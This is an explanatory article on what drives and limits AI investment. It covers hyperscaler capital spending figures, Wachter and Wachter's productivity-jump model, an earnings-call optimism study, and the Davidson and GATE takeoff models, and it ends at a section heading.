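# Rising Investment in AI: What Drives It and What Limits It

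## What is spent on AI and why spending might keep rising

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that companies, investors and governments commit to building and running AI systems. Much of it buys compute, which means computing work or the specialized chips that do it. Developers need compute to run early experiments and then to train a model, which means building it from data. They also need it for inference, the work a finished model does when it answers a question or carries out a task, and the cost of inference grows with use. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five American technology companies at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double the 2025 figure for 2026.

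The idea that AI spending can lead to more AI spending predates the current boom. As AI systems bring in more revenue, and as superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) seems more attainable, firms and governments have more reason to invest in AI. They buy chips and hire researchers to improve the systems. Better systems bring in more revenue or make superintelligence seem closer, which can lead to even more spending.

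How far this loop raises spending depends on how strongly each step affects the next. Suppose a 10 percent rise in spending improves AI enough to draw in a further 6 percent. The next rounds add 3.6 percent, then about 2.2, and spending settles roughly a quarter above its starting level. If the first 10 percent draws in 12 percent instead, and the pattern holds, each round is larger than the one before, and spending grows until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of electricity or investors losing patience.

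### Early statements of the idea

Rivalry between states entered the debate early. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people able to build superhuman AI might slow down or hold back out of caution. Shulman (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI, replied that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a reason to press on even with very dangerous research. By this argument, governments might fund AI even if it never makes money. Shulman proposed looking for evidence in the history of nuclear weapons.

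Investment has a more definite place in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives the chapter's model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort that goes into improving a system, to rise once AI reached human level, because its new abilities would attract interest and investment. He thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. He also described a "crossover", the point after which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work.

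The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on how its two terms change. The summary's writer doubted Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or moderately fast rise to superintelligence was likely, and tested the claim about money on one case, renewable energy. Public funding in the rich countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the oil crisis of 1979, yet the indicators of technical progress showed surprisingly little sign of the increase, and some continued in almost straight lines. The writer chose the case before seeing the result, which strengthens the evidence, but it is still a single case and a quick look at some graphs.

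The same page has an example of how weak a feedback loop can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, Google's own work speeds up by only 0.05 percent. To become close to 10 percent more productive, the staff would need a 10 percent improvement in the tools they use for nearly everything they do. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much of an AI developer's work its own AI can do and on how much money the AI attracts.

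Events have so far differed from Bostrom's expected order in one respect. He expected human-level AI to bring in the buyers of chips, but the surge in investment began in 2024, when systems still fell well short of human level in most kinds of work.

Better AI could also, in principle, reduce spending. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient could keep the same effective compute with half the chips. Some observers have predicted that AI firms will do this and spend less. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that more efficient algorithms will likely lead firms to spend more. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use sometimes raises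 demand so much that total consumption goes up. If the cost of a task halves, total spending rises only if customers ask for more than twice as many tasks. This has sometimes happened in energy markets, so it could happen with AI, but it may not.

### Capital expenditure, AI infrastructure and AI research

Journalists and companies use "AI spending" for quite different sums. The best documented is the capital expenditure (capex) of technology companies, which is what they pay for assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centers. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) gives a figure of "$750 billion in AI spending" for 2026, which is in effect the entire capital budgets of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta,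 added together and rounded up.

Those budgets also pay for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of hyperscaler spending, reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). (Fitzgerald gives the share as "over 73%", which his own dollar figures do not support.) AWS also sells plenty of storage and computing that has nothing to do with AI.

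AI infrastructure spending is the part of hyperscalers' capex that goes into chips and data centers for AI, plus similar spending by other companies. Headline capex figures do not separate it from other spending. A crude estimate takes the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and subtracts the roughly $150 billion they spent in each of 2022 and 2023, before the surge. This leaves about $75 billion for 2024 and $230 billion for 2025. The method overstates AI's share if spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services would have grown anyway, and understates it because some of the 2022 and 2023 spending already went to AI.

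It also leaves out other builders. For 2025, Wachter and Wachter count about $38 billion more from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and from four "neoclouds", younger firms that own data centers and rent out computing power. By 2026, the omitted companies had large budgets. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis from mid-November, lists $85.6 billion for SpaceX (whose budget also covers rockets), $38 billion for the neocloud CoreWeave and $27 billion for its competitor Nebius.

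*Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, took in about $60.1 billion from hyperscalers in its third quarter. That equals just under 30 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers spent in roughly the same months. AI's full share of their spending is probably well above that, since Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and chips need buildings and power. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are already part of their capex, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

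Spending on AI research is a narrower category that covers researchers' salaries and the compute for experiments and training runs. A laboratory that rents chips from a cloud company records the rent as an operating cost, but the cloud company has already recorded the chips as capex, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. Much of the new capacity is not used for research. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that inference made up "well over half" of AWS's AI revenue and was growing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Revenue is an imperfect guide to how the chips are used. Still, a data center that serves paying customers improves the next generation of AI mainly through the money it brings in, so capex could double without research doubling.

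### The record since 2022 and the plans for 2026

The five companies' capital expenditure barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024 and another 69 percent in 2025. Wachter and Wachter took these figures from company filings. In June 2026, they estimated that the total for 2026 would be $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' forecasts to investors.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have raised their spending guidance since the start of the year. Fitzgerald, who excludes Oracle, puts the combined figure for these three and Microsoft at about $640 billion or more in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. The small drop in October came from Microsoft, which cut its forecast by $5 billion, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity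 from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

Oracle's spending is hard to add to the other four companies' because its financial year ends in May. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) gives about $55.7 billion for the year to May 2026 and a forecast of $90–95 billion for the following year. The five-company total is between $776 billion and $835 billion, depending on which Oracle year one uses.

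Capital expenditure in billions of dollars (2022–2025 from Wachter and Wachter; guidance from Fitzgerald and, for Oracle, International Business Times):

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
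| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 720–740 without Oracle |

Part of the apparent jump in the last column for Microsoft and Oracle comes from differences in the periods covered. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for financial years ending in June, whereas its guidance is for calendar 2026, and Oracle's row skips a year.

The four companies' plans had not changed by November, when *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* still used the midpoints of their October guidance, about $730 billion in total. For 2027 Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, though neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five. In August Nvidia's Colette Kress forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers, though Nvidia sells the chips and gains from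 customers who believe the forecast. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays Financial Times reporting that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, more than three times its whole budget for 2026.

Investors are less sure that spending will keep rising. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, which makes their plans more dependent on investors' willingness to fund them.

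### Why the third-quarter totals differ

Finance.ua puts spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $207 billion for July to September 2026, while Fitzgerald puts it at over $210 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon is $78.7 billion, compared with Finance.ua's $75.8 billion, because he includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. The two sources agree to within rounding on the other three companies, at about $51.4 billion for Alphabet, $45.2 billion for Microsoft and $35 billion for Meta.

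Asianet Newsable gives another figure for Amazon, $77.3 billion. This is probably what the company paid for property and equipment before subtracting the proceeds of sales and incentives, and $75.8 billion is the amount after, though neither outlet explains its number. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* also uses $77.3 billion, but its total is only about $203 billion because it puts Microsoft at $39.4 billion and Meta at $33.9 billion. Those lower figures seem to be cash purchases without finance leases. Wachter and Wachter note that Meta's own definition of capex adds the principal it repays on such leases.

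The choice of definition makes a bigger difference over nine months. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending at over $515 billion since January. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, gives $496.7 billion for purchases of property and equipment, up 93 percent from $257.4 billion a year earlier. The rise is large under any definition, but comparisons between years are only safe within one source.

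### Shares of the American economy

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' capex equaled 0.6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022, 0.8 percent in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025, with 2.4 percent forecast for 2026. They put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5 percent. The five companies' capex also rose from 3.3 percent of private fixed investment (what American businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets) in 2022 to 7.1 percent in 2025, with 13.7 percent forecast for 2026. The autumn guidance would raise the 2026 share of GDP to between 2.5 and 2.7 percent, and adding SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius would bring it to about 3 percent.

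These ratios divide the companies' worldwide spending by American GDP, so a data center that Microsoft builds in Ireland raises the share even though it isn't American investment. The capex totals still include Amazon's warehouses. The GDP figures from 2025 onward are the two economists' projections, which assume 3 percent growth a year before inflation.

A share of GDP also doesn't measure how much AI spending adds to growth, because national accountants subtract imports. A chip from Taiwan is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent rise in American output over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points.

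## How expected profits determine how much firms invest

A company that spends $200 billion on chips and data centers in a year expects them to earn the money back. Under economists' standard rule, which applies to trucks and warehouses as well as data centers, a firm should keep adding capital, meaning lasting equipment and buildings, until one more unit would earn only its user cost. The user cost is what an asset must earn each year to be worth owning. It equals the return that investors require plus depreciation, the value that the asset loses over the year.

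### The user cost of chips and of other assets

Suppose a firm buys $100 of chips with money from investors who want a 15 percent annual return. After a year, the firm needs $115 of value to satisfy them. The chips lose a quarter of their value in that time, leaving $75, so they must also earn $40 during the year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

In general, the firm breaks even on its last dollar of capital when

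marginal product + (1 − δ) = 1 + r

The marginal product is what one extra dollar of capital earns in a year, δ is the share of its value that it loses, and r is the required return. Rearranging gives the rule:

marginal product = r + δ

If an extra dollar of chips would earn 50 cents a year and the user cost is 40 cents, the firm gains by buying it. If the dollar would earn only 30 cents, the firm has already bought too much. Firms must decide before they know what the chips will earn, so the expected marginal product must equal the user cost.

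Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent for AI capital, compared with 5 and 7 percent for the rest of the economy. A dollar of AI capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year, while a dollar of ordinary capital has to earn only 12. Of the 28-cent difference, 18 cents come from the short life of the chips and 10 from the higher return investors require for the risk.

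Both AI figures are uncertain. The 15 percent comes from the fund manager Vanguard, whose range is 10 to 25 percent. That range would put the user cost between 35 and 50 cents. The 25 percent corresponds to a chip life of four years, but most of the companies assume longer lives in their accounts. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years and its data centers over seven to 40 years, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon also moved to six years for its servers, then went back to five for some of them in February 2025 because AI technology was changing fast.

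Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. As an alternative, Wachter and Wachter assume that a third of the cost of an AI campus depreciates at 5 percent and the rest at 20 percent. The average depreciation rate is then 15 percent, and the user cost falls to 30 cents.

### A model with sudden jumps in productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the rule in reverse, to work out from the firms' spending what they must expect to earn. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

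Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity (which here includes the contribution of labor), and α is the share of income that goes to capital, which they set at one third. The marginal product of capital is then α × (z/K)^(1−α). It falls as a firm adds capital and rises when the capital becomes more productive.

Suppose a firm's last dollar of chips earns 40 cents, exactly what it needs to break even. If the firm doubles its capital and nothing else changes, this marginal product drops to about 25 cents and the extra chips lose money. If productivity instead jumps to 2.69 times its old level, the marginal product of the existing chips rises to 77 cents. The firm then buys more chips until the marginal product falls back to 40 cents, which happens when its capital has also grown to 2.69 times the old amount.

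In similar models that economists had used to study disasters, a disaster destroys capital and productivity in equal proportion, so the surviving firms have no reason to invest more. A jump in productivity, by contrast, leaves firms with the same capital but makes them want much more of it, so investment surges while they catch up.

Firms must choose their capital before they know whether another jump is coming, so even a chance of one raises investment today. If a jump would multiply productivity by J and has a probability p of arriving in the next year, it raises the expected marginal product by the factor

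Ω = (1 − p) + p × J^(1−α)

and the capital that a firm wants becomes

K = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

When there is no chance of a jump, Ω equals 1 and has no effect. If J is 2.69, firms want about 6 percent more capital when the chance of a jump is 4 percent, and 78 percent more when it is 50 percent. For the five largest spenders, a 50 percent chance raises desired capital from $1,670 billion to about $2,970 billion.

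If the jump then doesn't happen and the odds drop back to 4 percent, about 40 percent of that capital is surplus. Data centers could therefore sit idle even if building them was a reasonable bet at the time.

The probability cannot stay at 50 percent for long in this model. If investors require a 15 percent return, a permanent probability above about 9 percent a year would make expected productivity grow faster than investors discount future earnings, giving the AI sector infinite value. Wachter and Wachter therefore limit the high probability to two years.

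Cheaper finance also raises K in the formula. If the required return fell from 15 to 10 percent, firms would want about 22 percent more capital even if they expected nothing new from AI.

### How much productivity the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter treat the surge in spending from 2024 to 2027 as firms catching up with a single jump that had already happened. They set the chance of further jumps in those years at about zero and assume the required return has not changed. The amount of capital firms want then grows by exactly the factor J, whatever the required return is.

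They start from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If that money only replaced what wore out, and a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the companies owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027, spending comes to 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old stock and expand to the new size. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

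2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J)

Solving for J gives

J = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

The capital stock grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion. About $1,050 billion of the spending pays for this expansion, and the other $1,400 billion replaces equipment that has worn out or become obsolete. When chips last four years, even a company that has stopped growing needs a very large budget to replace them.

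The weakest input is the $1,090 billion for 2027, which makes up 44 percent of the total. No company had issued guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter built the figure from contracts, leases and recent growth. For example, Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Alphabet's future purchase commitments were $332 billion in March and later reached $924 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Such commitments make a sharp fall in investment in 2027 unlikely, but they don't establish a figure for that year because they run for several years and also cover energy and inventory.

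Leaving out 2027 brings the spending down to $1,362 billion and removes one year of replacement:

J = (1,362/620 + 0.75) / 1.5 ≈ 1.96

This second figure comes from applying the paper's formula to three years instead of four, and does not appear in the paper itself. Using the companies' autumn guidance for 2026 raises it slightly, to between 2.0 and 2.05. The figure is cautious because it assumes firms will have caught up by the end of 2026, although Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend more in 2027.

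Other choices change the result by at least as much. The formula places the whole expansion in 2024, but the companies are spending most of the money in 2026 and 2027, and recently bought chips have had little time to wear out. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that placing the expansion later would raise the estimate to between 3.4 and 5.0. A simple tally supports the lower end. If the stock starts at $620 billion, and each year a quarter is subtracted and that year's spending is added, it reaches about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original stock.

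Expectations have the opposite effect. If firms already think another jump is as likely as not, some of their current spending is a bet on that jump. In the model, the same growth in capital would then imply that productivity has so far risen by a factor of only about 1.9.

Slower depreciation also lowers the estimate. At 15 percent a year, the starting stock is $1,033 billion and the factor falls to 2.22. Wachter and Wachter report this but keep 2.69 as their main figure, arguing that the jump is a real change in productivity and should not depend on accounting conventions. This argument is not very convincing, because 2.69 comes from the same formula with a different depreciation rate.

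| Version of the calculation | Implied rise in AI productivity | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.69 times | Paper |
| Without 2027 | 1.96 times | Paper's formula, changed inputs |
| Depreciation of 15 percent | 2.22 times | Paper |
| Depreciation of 15 percent, without 2027 | 1.67 times | Paper's formula, changed inputs |
| Including xAI and smaller data-center owners | About 2.9 times | Paper's formula, changed inputs |
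| Expansion counted late | 3.4–5.0 times | Slides |
| Firms already expect even odds of another jump | About 1.9 times | Paper's equations, changed inputs |

Readers who prefer other assumptions can try them in the spreadsheet that Wachter and Wachter, in *AI transition calculator*, offer for download.

At a user cost of 40 cents per dollar, the $1,670 billion of capital in the main estimate has to earn about $670 billion a year after running costs. The requirement changes little if the chips depreciate more slowly, rising to about $690 billion, because the stock is larger but each dollar of it needs to earn less. Leaving out 2027 has a larger effect, reducing the requirement to just under $490 billion.

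### Three scenarios to 2030

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030, with each jump as large as the first. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. She and her co-author did not estimate these odds from investment data. After 2030 the odds fall to 4 percent a year, a figure they derive from stock prices.

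Two coin flips give three possible numbers of further jumps:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP | AI investment per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

The additions to GDP are cumulative totals to about 2030, on top of roughly 19 percent of ordinary growth. The abstract, results table and conclusion give 58 percentage points for the singularity scenario. The introduction gives "approximately 40", probably by mistake, because that is close to AI's 38.7 percent share of output in the same scenario.

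The last column matters most for whether spending keeps rising. In the moderate scenario, the first jump occurs and GDP ends up 5 percent higher, yet AI investment settles at about 40 percent of the 2027 estimate because firms only need to replace their capital once they have as much as they want. One further jump would keep spending near $1.2 trillion a year, not far above the 2027 estimate. For spending to keep growing, there must be repeated jumps, or at least rising expectations of them. On the call, Jessica Wachter said investment would slow massively if people stopped believing in further jumps.

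Jumps arrive by chance in this model, and spending more on AI does not make them more likely. The model therefore includes the investment that better AI attracts but leaves out any effect of that investment on AI progress.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail cases. This is a judgment about the model's assumptions, because the chance of at least one more jump in the model is 75 percent. The argument for the moderate scenario is that it depends least on the coin flips. It still depends on the 2027 estimate, and with a factor of 1.96 instead of 2.69 it would add about 3 percent to GDP.

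The GDP figures also leave out any benefit to the rest of the economy beyond what AI companies earn. If a hospital pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million, the figures exclude the extra $2 million. Jessica Wachter agreed with a questioner that the figures are therefore an underestimate.

### Why the estimate measures beliefs

Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from their choices. The spending would break even if AI productivity rose by a factor of 2.69. Managers who invest sensibly must expect a rise of about that size, but they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom has appeared in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

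The slides describe the estimate of 2.69 as both a lower bound and an upper bound, and both can be right because they refer to different things. The calculation assumes that firms invest until the last dollar earns no extra profit. But a company with market power might invest less to keep prices high, and a cautious manager might do so out of fear, so either could believe in a larger gain than the spending implies. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the gain managers believe in. If they are too optimistic, as in a bubble, it is an upper bound on the gain AI will deliver.

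Firms can also invest for reasons that have little to do with higher productivity. They may be racing to win a market that cannot support them all, or they may expect the government to rescue them if the investment fails. A questioner on the call raised the possibility of a rescue, which the model leaves out.

Firms may also invest to defend what they already earn. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google added more AI to its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots spread, and that the new feature was popular but made search less profitable. The user-cost rule can still justify such spending, because a firm compares its earnings with what it would earn if it didn't invest. If chips save $10 billion of advertising revenue that would otherwise go to a rival, they are worth $10 billion to Google. The economy gains much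 less, since the rival would have served the same users.

Wachter and Wachter test how much rivalry matters by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The results are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Even the lowest is a large gain. But the spread also points to a weakness in the method, because a company that takes customers from others will expand even if AI's productivity stays the same. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, so its 6.1 is probably due largely to its small starting size and large new contracts.

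Jessica Wachter describes herself as an AI optimist and thinks the expected gains are real. She said it is not unusual for a single listed company to triple its productivity, but it would be unusual for so many large ones to do so together. She added that she still needed to collect some of the data on this.

Task-based studies give much smaller numbers. In these studies, economists ask which tasks AI can do, how much it saves on each, and how much those tasks matter to the economy. Wachter and Wachter cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by a total of about 0.7 percent over ten years.

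The factor of 2.69 applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so it cannot be compared directly with Acemoglu's 0.7 percent. Wachter and Wachter compare his figure with the 5 percent in their moderate scenario, which they call an order of magnitude larger. But the 5 percent includes the output of all the extra chips and data centers. In their model, the jump in productivity raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent before firms add any capital, which adds about 2.9 percent to GDP, or roughly four times Acemoglu's figure.

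The remaining gap is large. The main advantage of Acemoglu's approach is that it doesn't depend on managers being right. But it can miss uses of AI that nobody has thought of yet, and he made his estimate before most of the recent spending. The investment figures are newer and reflect what companies know about their own customers, but they also reflect any mistakes managers make.

### Whether optimism about AI raises investment

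Managers' statements to investors are a more direct measure of what they believe. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), a short study by two US central bank economists, uses transcripts of the calls in which American public companies discuss their quarterly results. The economists counted the positive words in sentences that mention AI or a related term and subtracted the number of negative ones. They divided the result by the number of sentences in the whole call, so a company scores high if it talks about AI often and favorably.

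A company counted as AI-positive in a given quarter if its score was more than one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average for 2012 to 2025. Almost no companies met this test in 2016, but nearly one in four did by the third quarter of 2025.

Companies that were optimistic about AI also invested more. In the first three quarters of 2025, their capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster than that of other firms. Since the start of 2024, they have accounted for all the growth in capital spending by public companies, while spending by the rest has fallen slightly. Research and development spending shows a similar pattern.

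This does not show that optimism caused the investment. A company that has committed $100 billion to data centers has to justify the decision to its shareholders, so the spending could explain the optimistic language. Strong orders from cloud customers could also make managers more optimistic and lead them to invest more. The study cannot separate these explanations because it only compares two groups of companies. Separating them would require something that changed managers' optimism without changing their companies' orders.

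The result also depends heavily on a few companies. In 2025, AI-positive firms added about 11 percentage points to the growth of physical investment by all public companies, and those in the top 1 percent by assets accounted for 10 of the 11. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many of the smaller AI-positive firms barely increased their investment, so optimism about AI alone is not enough to produce a surge in capital spending.

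Smaller companies can still affect total investment through the computing power they rent. When they are enthusiastic about AI, they order more from the hyperscalers, which build data centers to meet that demand. The San Francisco Fed economists found support for this in the large companies' calls, where managers attributed their spending to demand from cloud customers. If that demand is lower than expected, the few companies that own the chips will bear most of the loss.

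## Models in which better AI attracts more investment

Other models include the effect of investment on AI progress, which Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out. In these models, chips and research add to effective compute, which developers use to train AI that can do a larger share of human work. The economy then produces more, and people can invest part of the extra output back in AI.

The last step of the loop is the hardest to model because someone has to decide how much to invest. In one of the two best-known models, spending speeds up once investors notice what AI can do. In the other, a hypothetical planner foresees the benefits and invests immediately.

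### Davidson's model and its wake-up assumption

Tom Davidson built the first model while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes the model, which builds on an earlier forecast called Bio Anchors. That forecast has three inputs: the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of the largest training runs. AGI here means AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's median guess for the first input was 10³⁶ FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to measure compute.

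Bio Anchors assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at a steady rate. Davidson made their progress depend on research spending, which he expected to accelerate as AGI came closer. He also let AI do part of the research. He guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20 percent of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40 percent.

Davidson focused on the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected the effective compute in training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take a little under six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he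 gave about a 50 percent chance that the period would last less than three years and an 80 percent chance that it would last less than ten.

Spending has a large effect on these times. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. If investors put 5 percent of the extra $10 trillion into research, they would more than quadruple the total. They could also enlarge training runs quickly by using more of the world's existing chips, which is central to his fastest scenarios. This option runs out once training already uses a large share of those chips.

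In the model, spending grows faster after a "wake-up" threshold. One critic of the model puts this threshold at the point where AI can do 6 percent of cognitive labor. By Davidson's conversion, automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks corresponds to an economic impact of $3 trillion a year.

Investors seem to have responded before AI reached that threshold. In 2023 Davidson put AI's impact at less than $100 billion a year and took this as a sign that AI could not readily automate even 1 percent of tasks. The big technology companies' capital spending rose by half the next year. Nobody has measured what share of tasks AI could have done in 2024, so AI may have crossed the threshold by then, but investors more likely acted on what they expected it to do later.

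The larger problem is that Davidson simply assumed the wake-up, in which investment rises faster once enough important actors see AI's economic and strategic potential. Answering a reader's questions about the report, he called it a significant weakness that he had not modeled firms' incentives to invest or derived their spending from future profits. He also said the assumption could fail if AI companies capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion. His model can therefore show what would follow from a surge in spending, but it gives no independent reason to expect one.

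### How GATE turns investment into output

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to fill this gap with GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means that investment is a result of the model rather than an assumption. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a "social planner" who controls the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips and the facilities around them, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner makes these choices to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

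GATE has three modules, which cover compute, automation and production. In the compute module, effective compute changes for three reasons:

change in effective compute = gains from better software − depreciation + new chips

Unlike better hardware, which only helps with new chips, better software also makes existing chips more useful. Epoch AI's researchers cite estimates that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and that about 30 percent of compute hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Even if the halving took 16 months, effective compute would grow by nearly a fifth in a year when nobody bought chips, provided software research continued.

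The planner cannot expand the stock of chips quickly without paying more for them. The extra expense is an adjustment cost, which in GATE stands for bottlenecks in the supply chain. If the planner adds new compute equal to a share x of the existing stock in one year, the formula in the paper implies that each unit costs

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

times its normal price on average. Here a sets how soon the bottlenecks appear and χ sets how steeply the costs climb. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, adding a tenth of the existing stock raises the average price by 10 percent. Adding as much compute as already exists makes it 2.3 times as expensive, and adding three times as much makes it seven times as expensive.

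The automation module converts compute into work. Some of the compute is used for training, which determines the tasks AI can do. Between a lower threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. For example, if AI can already do 10 percent of tasks and full automation is nine tenfold steps away, each step adds 10 points. The rest of the compute runs the trained AI. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. A planner can also make a smaller AI model do harder tasks by using more compute to run it, but only up to a limit.

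GATE's production module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital and resources in fixed supply, such as land. It treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one task reduces the value of the others. If AI can write any amount of software but people must still install the machines that use it, the number of installers limits production. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Its strength depends on a negative parameter, ρ, with a default value of −0.65.

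Even if AI supplied unlimited labor for every task it can do, the tasks that still need people would limit the total supply of effective labor. The table gives this limit as a multiple of the supply without AI. The figures come from applying the production formula with the default ρ and do not appear in the paper.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if displaced workers move to other tasks | Ceiling if they cannot move |
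|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

Even with Baumol effects this strong, growth can therefore become very fast long before full automation. When Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran the model with its default settings, world output grew by more than 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, required AI that could do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

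### Why the planner spends $25 trillion

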